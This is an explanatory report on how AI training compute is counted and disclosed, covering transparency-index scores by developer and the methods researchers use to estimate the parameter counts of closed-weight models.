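In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) calculates the training compute for Google's Gemma 3 12B in three ways. Training the student alone took 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the compute the teacher used to produce its outputs brings the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the first figure. (The rule of thumb would put the student alone at about 0.9 × 10²⁴, so the paper's method evidently counts operations that the rule omits.) Including the teacher's training reflects where the student's abilities came from, but if one teacher has five students, the same training run is counted in all five totals.

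Erben and colleagues take the middle option and count the outputs of a finished teacher but not its training. Their proposed rule gives odd results for DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek made by training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. The rule would leave out the specialists' training, but would have counted all of it if DeepSeek had merged their weights instead. The developers of K2-Horizon used both methods for their smallest model, merging specialists and then refining the result by distillation.

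Reused models raise a similar problem. A developer can start from someone else's open-weight model, train it a little further and truthfully report a very small amount of compute. Including the compute from the original training would be more informative, but the first developer may never have published that figure. If a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest single contribution, 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than the total of 10²⁶. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. For EU rules on modified models, the test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's compute.

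Experiments can make up most of the total, as they did for Writer's Palmyra X5. Most proposals leave them out, on the grounds that failed attempts teach developers something but contribute nothing directly to the finished model. Excluding them is reasonable when estimating what a model can do, but it is misleading when estimating what the model cost to develop. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.576 million for V3 is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and, as the company states, excludes earlier research and experiments.

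### Proposals for standard reporting

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, proposes counting every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. It would exclude discarded runs and calculations repeated only to save memory. Developers could use either the parameter method or the hardware method and ignore items that together change the total by less than 5 percent.

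Erben and colleagues agree on much of this but want developers to report both methods. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap would suggest a mistake or missing compute. They would use an average of the two as the official figure, although the main text of their study specifies the geometric mean and the annex specifies the harmonic mean. They would let developers leave out smaller activities that together made up less than 20 percent of the total.

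The EU's guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30 percent, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Such margins allow for imprecise measurement, but not for disagreement among developers about what to measure. The two highest figures for Gemma 3 12B differ by a factor of more than two, and both may be accurate.

One objection to standard reporting is the burden it would place on companies. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute used for their models. Erben and colleagues doubt that this is a serious obstacle for large developers, which spend so much on compute that they have good reason to account for it carefully. Confidentiality is a stronger objection. The parameter method requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, both of which many companies treat as secrets. The hardware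 method uses chip numbers and running times, which reveal less about a model's design. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation.

Developers may also try to work around fixed rules. If the compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count, a company can put more of its compute into the teacher. If regulators then rewrite the rule, companies that planned around the old one may face new duties in the middle of a project.

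Some critics question whether a more accurate compute total is worth the effort. Epoch AI and its co-authors note that a model with tools such as web search or a coding environment can do far more than the same model without them, with no extra training compute. They still consider compute useful for choosing which models to test more closely, because developers can estimate it before training starts and the most capable models tend to be among those trained with the most compute. A rough estimate is enough when a model is far from the cutoff for such testing, but near the cutoff the decision may depend on whether the total includes the teacher model's compute.

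Developers can avoid some of these arguments by publishing the parts as well as the total. Thomson's report does this stage by stage. On a much smaller scale, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for about 61,000 GPU-hours of experiments, including roughly 1,000 for failed runs, pilots and calibration, and separately lists another 3,500 for synthetic data. For closed-weight models used through an API, the paper gives only a cost, about $2,800. Customers of such services are not shown how much computation their requests use.

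## How much developers disclose

Outsiders can look up the size of most open-weight models and roughly estimate their training compute, but they can do neither for most leading closed-weight models. The evidence comes mainly from two audits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their flagship models. A newer study scores 41 individual downloadable releases on what their developers published about pre-training.

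### How the index works

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the index is from December 2025. Its scores describe models that are now about a year and a half old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, because they considered these companies too significant to leave out. The other ten have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

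Of the 100 questions, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. Only nine concern compute, and four cover "model information" such as size and architecture. Every question counts equally, so a company gains as much from publishing its whistleblower policy as from publishing its training compute. A high total therefore shows that a company is open in general, but not necessarily about size and compute.

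The rules for earning a point are often strict. For the compute of the final training run, a company must give a figure that covers every training stage and explain how it got that figure. The point for basic properties requires the types of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture, so a company that publishes everything except the size doesn't earn it. Other points are easier to earn than they look. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earns the point for disclosing what user data it trained on by stating that it does not train on customers' prompts. A company that lacks its own energy figures can earn the energy point by naming the supplier that has them.

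Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed in 89.4 percent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The final scores partly reflect how much work each company was willing to put into responding.

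The high agreement suggests that the rules are clear, but it doesn't show that the companies' answers are true. The researchers had no way to check most of those answers. Writer got full marks for compute despite the inconsistent chip figures in its report.

The researchers could also have missed information about the six companies that sent nothing, so they had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found material that people had missed on 8 to 17 questions per company, mostly about policies and usage. It found at most one extra item per company about the resources used to build the model, which include compute. A careless search is therefore unlikely to explain the low compute scores.

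The researchers scored IBM and Google, which both have partnerships with the researchers' institutions, and one researcher took a job at Google after the scores were final. The researchers disclose all this and say it did not affect the results.

### Scores for size and compute

The average total score was 41 out of 100, according to the project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper gives two different scores for both Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores, which are the ones that fit the published average.

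| Company | Model | Public weights | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | 9 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 | 0 | 0 |
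| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Companies earned an average of 38 percent of the points for model information, but hardly any scored close to that. All five open-weight developers got three or four points out of four. Among the closed-weight developers, Writer got three points, Anthropic got one, and the other six got none. Anthropic's point was for saying which other models Claude 4 derives from. Only the open-weight developers and Writer disclosed their model's size along with its other basic properties.

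The open-weight developers score high mostly because releasing a model's weights also reveals its size. Writer is the only company in the table that disclosed a parameter count it could have kept secret.

The average score for compute was 26 percent, raised by IBM and Writer, which got every point. The other eleven companies together earned 12 of a possible 99 points, seven of them for naming who owned the computers. DeepSeek scored highest of the eleven, with points for disclosing its chips, the training time, the owner of the hardware and the division of compute among its teams.

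IBM and Writer were also the only companies to state how much compute the final training run took, and their models are far smaller than the largest ones. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, of which only $2 million was for the final pre-training run. Wan and colleagues compared the scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that companies disclosed the least about the models that probably used the most compute.

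Ten of the thirteen companies published nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Among large American technology companies, only Meta and IBM gave any such figure. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Each company's score is for a single model. Mistral and xAI were scored on closed-weight models, although both have released the weights of others.

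### Comparisons between groups of companies

Open-weight developers averaged 50 points in total, and closed-weight developers averaged 35. IBM accounts for most of the difference, since the open-weight average drops to 39 without it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models were the most prominent at the time, averaged 30, below the closed-weight average. They released their model weights, which OpenAI did not, but told the public less than OpenAI did about their companies and products.

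The differences by business model are larger. Wan and colleagues classed a company as a hybrid if it had both its own API and a mobile app in Google's store, as a business supplier if it had only the API, and as a consumer company if it had only the app. The four business suppliers averaged 68, the seven hybrids 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, 23. Business customers may ask more questions about what they are buying. But Amazon, also a business supplier, scored 39, with one point for compute and none for model information. The group's high average comes from the other three suppliers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

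The nine American companies averaged 43 and the four others 36. Without IBM, the American average is also about 36. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from questions about usage, monitoring and accountability. The researchers concede that they may have missed some Chinese material, although a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching. They also acknowledge that some questions may be based on Western ways of doing things. A Chinese company might deal with its government through channels that the questions don't cover.

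DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese companies, disclosed more about size and compute than most of the American companies, although the total scores give the opposite impression. Together they earned 5 of 18 possible points for compute and 6 of 8 for model information. The seven American companies other than IBM and Writer earned 5 of 63 for compute and 4 of 28 for model information.

With only thirteen companies, moving one between groups can create or remove a difference in their averages. The paper reports that established technology firms averaged 46 and startups 36, and it lists xAI among the established firms. But the published scores give an average of 46 only if xAI is left out of that group. With xAI included, the averages are 41 for the established firms and 40 for the startups.

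The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored closer together than the rest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members publish. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

### Whether companies disclose less than before

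The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), leads with a fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Most of that fall occurred because they scored a different set of developers. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22, while the five developers that dropped out had averaged a little over 60.

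Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Many became harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any description of its model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Other changes made the index easier, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The paper gives examples of companies' answers changing on the nine unchanged questions but no average score for them, so there is no like-for-like figure for the fall in scores.

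The share of contacted companies that wrote their own reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Companies often use these reports to disclose things they have never published before. In 2024 they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which explains much of the rise in the average score from 37 in 2023, when the researchers relied entirely on public material. In 2025 the companies that wrote reports scored 54 on average, and those that didn't scored 25.

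Part of that gap would exist anyway. On six questions that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as the weights or a change log, the companies that wrote reports still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5. The drop in participation also affects disclosure itself, not just its measurement, because a company that stops answering the researchers' questions gives the public less information.

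The average also does not show the large changes in individual companies' scores. Among the nine companies in both editions, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral's flagship changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B in the 2024 edition to the closed-weight Medium 3 in 2025, and the company sent no report that year. Meta published a technical report for earlier Llama models but none for Llama 4. Stanford HAI adds that Google was so late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took the matter up.

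The strongest evidence of a decline is in the individual answers. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its flagship model, Jurassic-2, took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and 1.2 trillion tokens of data. It also listed the hardware it used, which was 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it gave no figures for compute, electricity or data for its new flagship, Jamba 1.6, and said only that it had used about 1,500 chips, roughly 60 percent of them Nvidia's. It disclosed less even though it made the weights of Jamba 1.6 public, whereas Jurassic-2 had been available only as a service. AI21 Labs still came third in the index.

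OpenAI made a smaller change of the same kind. It named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.

Wan and colleagues list Meta's hardware disclosure as a partial step backward because Meta had earlier reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips without giving the number of chips. However, chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute than a number of chips alone.

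### Changes from one open release to the next

*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 questions about pre-training from the 2025 index to 41 old and new releases from 17 model families. Using the same list for every release avoids the problem of changing questions. Seven questions are about how the developer acquired its data, three about how it processed the data, five about properties of the data such as size and languages, and four about compute. The other five cover training methods, the models a release derives from, and the overlap between training data and tests.

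The scores range from 1 to 18. The table shows the ten families with more than one release in the study.

| Model family | Type | Scores out of 24, oldest release first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
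| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | Open-source | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (LLM360) | Open-source | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Open-source | 16, 16 |

These families allow 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it. The score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. In total, the falls came to 38 points and the rises to 28, a net loss of less than half a point per release. This decline is much smaller than the index's headline suggests, and it covers only models whose weights are public.

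Some of this small decline may not be real. Islam and Zaman assessed the documentation available in 2026, so developers of older models had had more time to add to it. They also credited a release with its predecessor's documentation only if the developer said it still applied, so a developer that changed nothing but didn't say so would lose points. And some of the comparisons are not between a model and its true successor. Phi's last fall, from 7 to 3, is from Phi-4 to a small multimodal version of it.

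DeepSeek has the longest record and never regained a point it lost. With V3 it lost two points it had earned for explaining how it processed its data, and gained one for naming the type and number of its chips. It lost the chip point with V3.2. With V4-Flash it lost the point it had earned for saying which models a release derives from.

Two models can get the same total score even when their developer discloses different things about them. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained points for its web crawler, the subject areas of its data and its hardware, and lost points for training compute, compute provider and derivation.

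Meta became vaguer about the Llama models' training data, even as other documentation improved again. For Llama 1, it named seven sources and their shares, including 67 percent from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and 4.5 percent from Wikipedia. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it described its data processing in detail and gave percentages for broad categories such as code and multilingual text, but still did not name its sources.

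The sample leans toward well-documented models because a release normally needed a technical report to qualify, which would exclude a release like Grok 2. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and both authors then checked every decision. The second author saw the first author's work, so there is no independent measure of their agreement.

### Open-weight and open-source releases

The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and the 14 open-source ones averaged 16.1. The lowest open-source score (14) was higher than the highest open-weight score (10).

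Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Islam and Zaman classed a release as open-source if its developer provided substantial access to the training code and to the data or information about it. Two of the 24 criteria cover much the same things, namely whether the training code is public and whether outsiders could reassemble the data. All 14 open-source releases met both criteria and none of the 27 open-weight ones did, which accounts for two points of the 11-point gap.

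Four other questions, about licensed data and data from the developer's own users, account for nearly four more points. A developer can score on these questions by stating that it used no such data, which is easy for a project that trained only on public text. A company that trains on licensed books and customer conversations has to disclose much more for the same credit. Almost all the open-source releases got these points, and almost none of the open-weight ones did.

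Compute accounts for only about one point of the gap. On the four compute questions, open-source releases averaged 1.7 points and open-weight releases 0.6. Publishing code and data evidently doesn't lead developers to report how much compute they used.

The 14 open-source releases make up a third of the sample, a much larger share than among well-known models. None of Mozilla's 16 notable releases met a similar standard for data.

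### What a score of zero can hide

Only two of the 41 releases, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for final training compute. The developers of the other 39 did not necessarily keep their compute secret.

Islam and Zaman scored Llama 3.1 zero on compute, even though Meta states the model's pre-training compute, because the rule also requires an explanation of how the developer measured or estimated the figure, and they found no adequate one. DeepSeek-V3 also got no points for compute or training time, although its report gives the parameters, tokens and chip-hours. On these items, both models got the same score as they would have if their developers had published nothing.

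Scorers can also interpret the same rule differently. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 points for disclosure of its training time and compute provider. Islam and Zaman used identically worded questions to score V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, and gave it neither point. DeepSeek may have published more about R1, but the scorers could also have differed in how strictly they judged similar documents.

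For many purposes, whether outsiders can work out the compute matters more than whether the developer states it in the approved form. All 41 releases have public weights, so anyone can find the number of active parameters. The developers of 37 also published the size of their training data. Where that figure is in tokens and includes repeated text, the rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of pre-training compute. Outsiders can therefore estimate compute for as many as nine in ten of these models, compared with the one in twenty that met the formal criterion.

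Of the thirteen companies in the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer published the size of their training data, so the same calculation is possible for their models. It isn't possible for Jamba 1.6, because AI21 Labs released the weights but no longer gives the token count. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have published neither the parameter count nor the training data size of their flagship models.

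## How outsiders estimate undisclosed sizes

Companies that don't publish their models' sizes still let customers use the models. Any customer can measure how fast a model responds, its price, which obscure facts it gets right and how accurately it reproduces famous books, all of which depend partly on its number of parameters. Researchers have tried to estimate size from these measurements. They usually take a measurement on models of known size, find how it changes with size, and apply the same relationship to a model whose size is secret. Other factors, such as the training data or the chips, also affect the measurements and distort the estimate.

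### Speed and price

On the same hardware, a model with more active parameters is slower and costs more to run. Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used this relationship in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to estimate the sizes of the leading closed-weight models of late 2024.

When Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size, OpenAI served the model at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These differences suggest that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4, but they don't show how much smaller. To estimate that, Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs, which calculates how fast and how cheaply a model of a given size can run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an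 eighth of the size of GPT-4. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, which puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion.

Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet more slowly, at about 60 tokens per second, and charged $15 per million output tokens. A company with a very efficient setup might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed Anthropic was making a healthy profit and inferred that its model was considerably smaller than GPT-4. He guessed 400 billion parameters.

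Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The error could be larger, because the method was not tested on a set of models with known sizes, and OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. If GPT-4 had half as many parameters as Erdil assumed, the estimate for GPT-4o would also halve. Outsiders also don't know which chips a company uses, how many bits it stores each parameter in, or how many requests it processes at once. They don't know its profit margin either, so if it cuts its prices to win customers, their estimate of its model's size will fall.

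Speed and price depend more on active parameters than on total parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still be fast and cheap.

Erdil also saw about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. That generation came out in 2025, and outsiders still can't confirm whether the forecast was right.

### Factual recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it can reproduce instead of from how it runs. A model can't work out the year in which a small museum opened, as it could the answer to a sum, so it must have stored that fact in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that a parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so a model that can reproduce more obscure facts should have more parameters.

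The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when a university, bridge or town was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. In the original scoring, a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a point. A model's accuracy was the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

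Li ran the test on 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

Each tenfold increase in size raises the logarithm by 1 and so adds 14.7 percentage points to the score. The logarithm is 2 for 100 billion parameters, so a typical model of that size would score 0.147 × 2 + 0.132, or about 43 percent.

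To estimate the size of a closed-weight model, Li turned the formula around:

log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10 to the power of 3.99 is about 9,800, so GPT-5.5 would have about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion, parameters. Li gives 9.7 trillion, presumably from unrounded coefficients. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 percent, which gives 3.73, or about 5.3 trillion parameters.

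Using the formula in reverse, to estimate parameter counts from accuracy, magnifies small errors. One percentage point of accuracy changes the estimate by 17 percent, and seven points change it by a factor of three. Open-weight models' accuracy often differs from the formula's prediction by several points, so Li gave GPT-5.5 a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

To test the method, Li left out one open-weight model at a time and predicted its size from the others. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.59 of the true size, and 88 percent were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. The method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

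Even this test provides little evidence about GPT-5.5, because hardly any of the open-weight models were of a comparable size. The largest were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with about a trillion each. Li extrapolated the line beyond 1.6 trillion parameters.

### The dispute over Li's estimates

Two outside researchers reran the analysis in the spring of 2026 and found two serious problems with it.

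One problem was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, whereas the paper allowed a model's score on a tier to fall below zero if it gave enough wrong answers. This mostly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know an answer, and made the line relating score to size too flat. On a flat line, a model needs many more parameters to gain a few points, so the high scores of the closed-weight models led to enormous size estimates. After the corrections, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 28 points instead of 14.7.

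The other problem was that about 130 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, so a model could lose a point for a correct answer. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 used a name shared by at least two researchers with many citations. Another question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys have changed the answer.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 from 5.3 trillion to 1.4 trillion. The line also fitted the open-weight models less well, and the 90 percent range for GPT-5.5 became 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers presented the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the estimate depends heavily on the scoring method, not as the model's true size.

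Li agreed, and published estimates for other combinations of settings, with or without a penalty for wrong answers, with or without the floor at zero, and using either all the open-weight models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed-weight models.

Li chose the original settings because they fitted the open-weight models best, but that fit doesn't show which settings are right for much larger models. The two researchers found that a milder penalty fitted the open-weight models slightly better than Li's settings did, but it gave sizes for the closed-weight models that they thought were too low.

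In the revised paper, Li drops the penalty, fixes many of the questions, uses 93 open-weight models and emphasizes the ranges. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Opus 4.6 has 1.6 trillion (range 0.5 to 5.1 trillion). The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is half the original and three times the corrected one.

Several of the paper's other findings held up. Larger models answer more questions about obscure facts correctly, and the gain for each tenfold increase in size is fairly steady. Newer models don't do better than older ones of the same size. Across 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026, Li found a change of −0.1 percentage points per month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two researchers tried several variations of the analysis and got the same result each time. This lack of change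 matters for estimating size, because a test goes out of date quickly if models of the same size keep improving on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points per month.

A third finding, that total parameter count predicts factual recall better than active parameter count in mixture-of-experts models, held up in a weaker form. The total count presumably predicts better because the model stores facts across all its experts. But the two researchers pointed out that most models in the sample have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range makes the active count look less predictive than it is. Measured by the typical error in predicted size, the active count was only about 13 percent worse.

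Nobody has solved the problem of estimating the size of models that refuse to answer. In the revised scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15 percent of the questions and the newer one declined 85 percent. If the gap in accuracy were due to size alone, the newer model would be more than twenty times smaller. Li thinks most of the gap comes from the newer model's caution, and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

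### Memorized texts

Almost every developer trains on text from the public internet, which contains many copies of the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize such texts more exactly. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this relationship to calculate a model's minimum size.

Nikolić gave each model short fragments of 37 famous texts and asked for the next word. After "be or not to be that is the", for example, the right answer is "question". The fragments were 4 to 24 words long. Each model also got fragments of four obscure texts, to show how well it could guess words it hadn't memorized. This produced 444 accuracy figures per model, which a standard statistical technique then reduced to the single score that best separated the models.

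For 19 open-weight dense models, that score tracked size closely:

parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × score)

A model with a score of 0 would have about 41 billion parameters, and each additional point multiplies the size by about 1.9. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two. The method therefore uses half the estimate as the model's minimum size.

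It also compares the target with each of the 19 models directly. If the target is significantly more accurate across the texts than a model with 70 billion parameters, the target probably has at least 70 billion. In tests on pairs of dense models, about 90 percent of these conclusions were correct. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

The sizes of dense models are easier to estimate, but most large models today are mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić tried the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models with public weights. All were at least as large as their estimated lower bounds, but the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

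Nikolić argues that the estimate for a mixture-of-experts model can't exceed its total size, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the formula gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion. The lower bound was valid only because the method halves the estimate, which gave 151 billion. The method's sixteen successes are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the next bound will be valid.

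Among closed-weight models, Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest bound, 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both got 405 billion, the size of the largest dense models available for comparison. A direct comparison can't give a higher bound than that, however large the target is.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got a lower bound of 111 billion parameters. Four of the open-weight models got the same bound, though their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion. OpenAI could therefore have more than doubled the size of its models without changing the bound. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger and improved them in other ways, but lower bounds can't show that.

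The method depends on models having been trained on the famous texts about equally often. There is some evidence for this. When the famous texts are ranked by how easily a model continues them, the order is largely the same for models from different developers, while rankings of the obscure texts differ much more. A model specialized heavily in programming might have lost much of what it learned from literature and would look too small, as would one trained for copyright reasons not to recite books. Models that reason before answering could look too large, so Nikolić left out any whose reasoning can't be switched off, including OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models.

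### Statistical traces and response times

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct a model's architecture without testing its knowledge. They began with the hidden dimension, the number of values the model uses to represent each token internally.

A researcher can work out a model's hidden dimension from its output. Before choosing a token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000 of them. It calculates all these scores from the same short list of internal numbers, and the hidden dimension is the length of that list. If the hidden dimension were 2, the scores could vary in only two independent ways. After seeing the scores for two different prompts, a researcher could calculate the scores for any third prompt as a weighted sum of the first two.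 With a hidden dimension of 4,096, this becomes possible after 4,096 prompts. The researcher can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting how many prompts it takes before the scores for any new prompt can be calculated from earlier ones.

Two research teams showed in 2024 that this works on commercial services. Their methods needed an option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which the major providers have since removed or restricted. Ellis and colleagues use only the probability of the token the model picks, which some services still report. They have to sample each prompt many times to collect enough different tokens, so their method needs 12 to 190 times as much text as one of the 2024 methods.

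Ellis and colleagues estimate a model's number of layers from its response times. When a prompt is very long, most of the delay before the first word of the answer comes from relating the prompt's tokens to one another. In a standard model, this time grows with the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues measured this relationship on models they ran themselves, then used it to solve for the number of layers in another model.

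They then calculate the parameter count by assuming a typical design. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which they use by default, the formula is roughly:

parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary × hidden dimension + 13 × layers × hidden dimension²

An estimate for a model with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 1.0 billion parameters for the input and output embeddings and 7.0 billion for the layers, for a total of 8 billion.

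Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open-weight models. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23 percent on average. They got it exactly right for four models, but the hardest cases were off by 49 to 64 percent. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53 percent when the researchers knew the hidden dimension and about 65 percent when they had to estimate it. For smaller models, the error was often more than 100 percent.

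These errors would be acceptable if nothing else were known about a model, but the leading closed-weight models are probably much harder to estimate than the ones tested. The largest test model had 30 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues also used the real proportions of a model's design where they had them, and nobody outside the company has those for a closed-weight model. They have not tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as companies serve them, or on varied hardware and software. Timing may miss most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, because the inactive experts add little to the delay.

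The method is also expensive. It used a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

Newer models may not follow the timing formula. Epoch AI measured how long several of them took to start answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the delay grew faster and faster as prompts got longer, as the formula predicts. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it grew almost linearly. The results for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but also consistent with linear growth. Epoch AI concludes that the two companies probably designed their models to handle long texts in very different ways.

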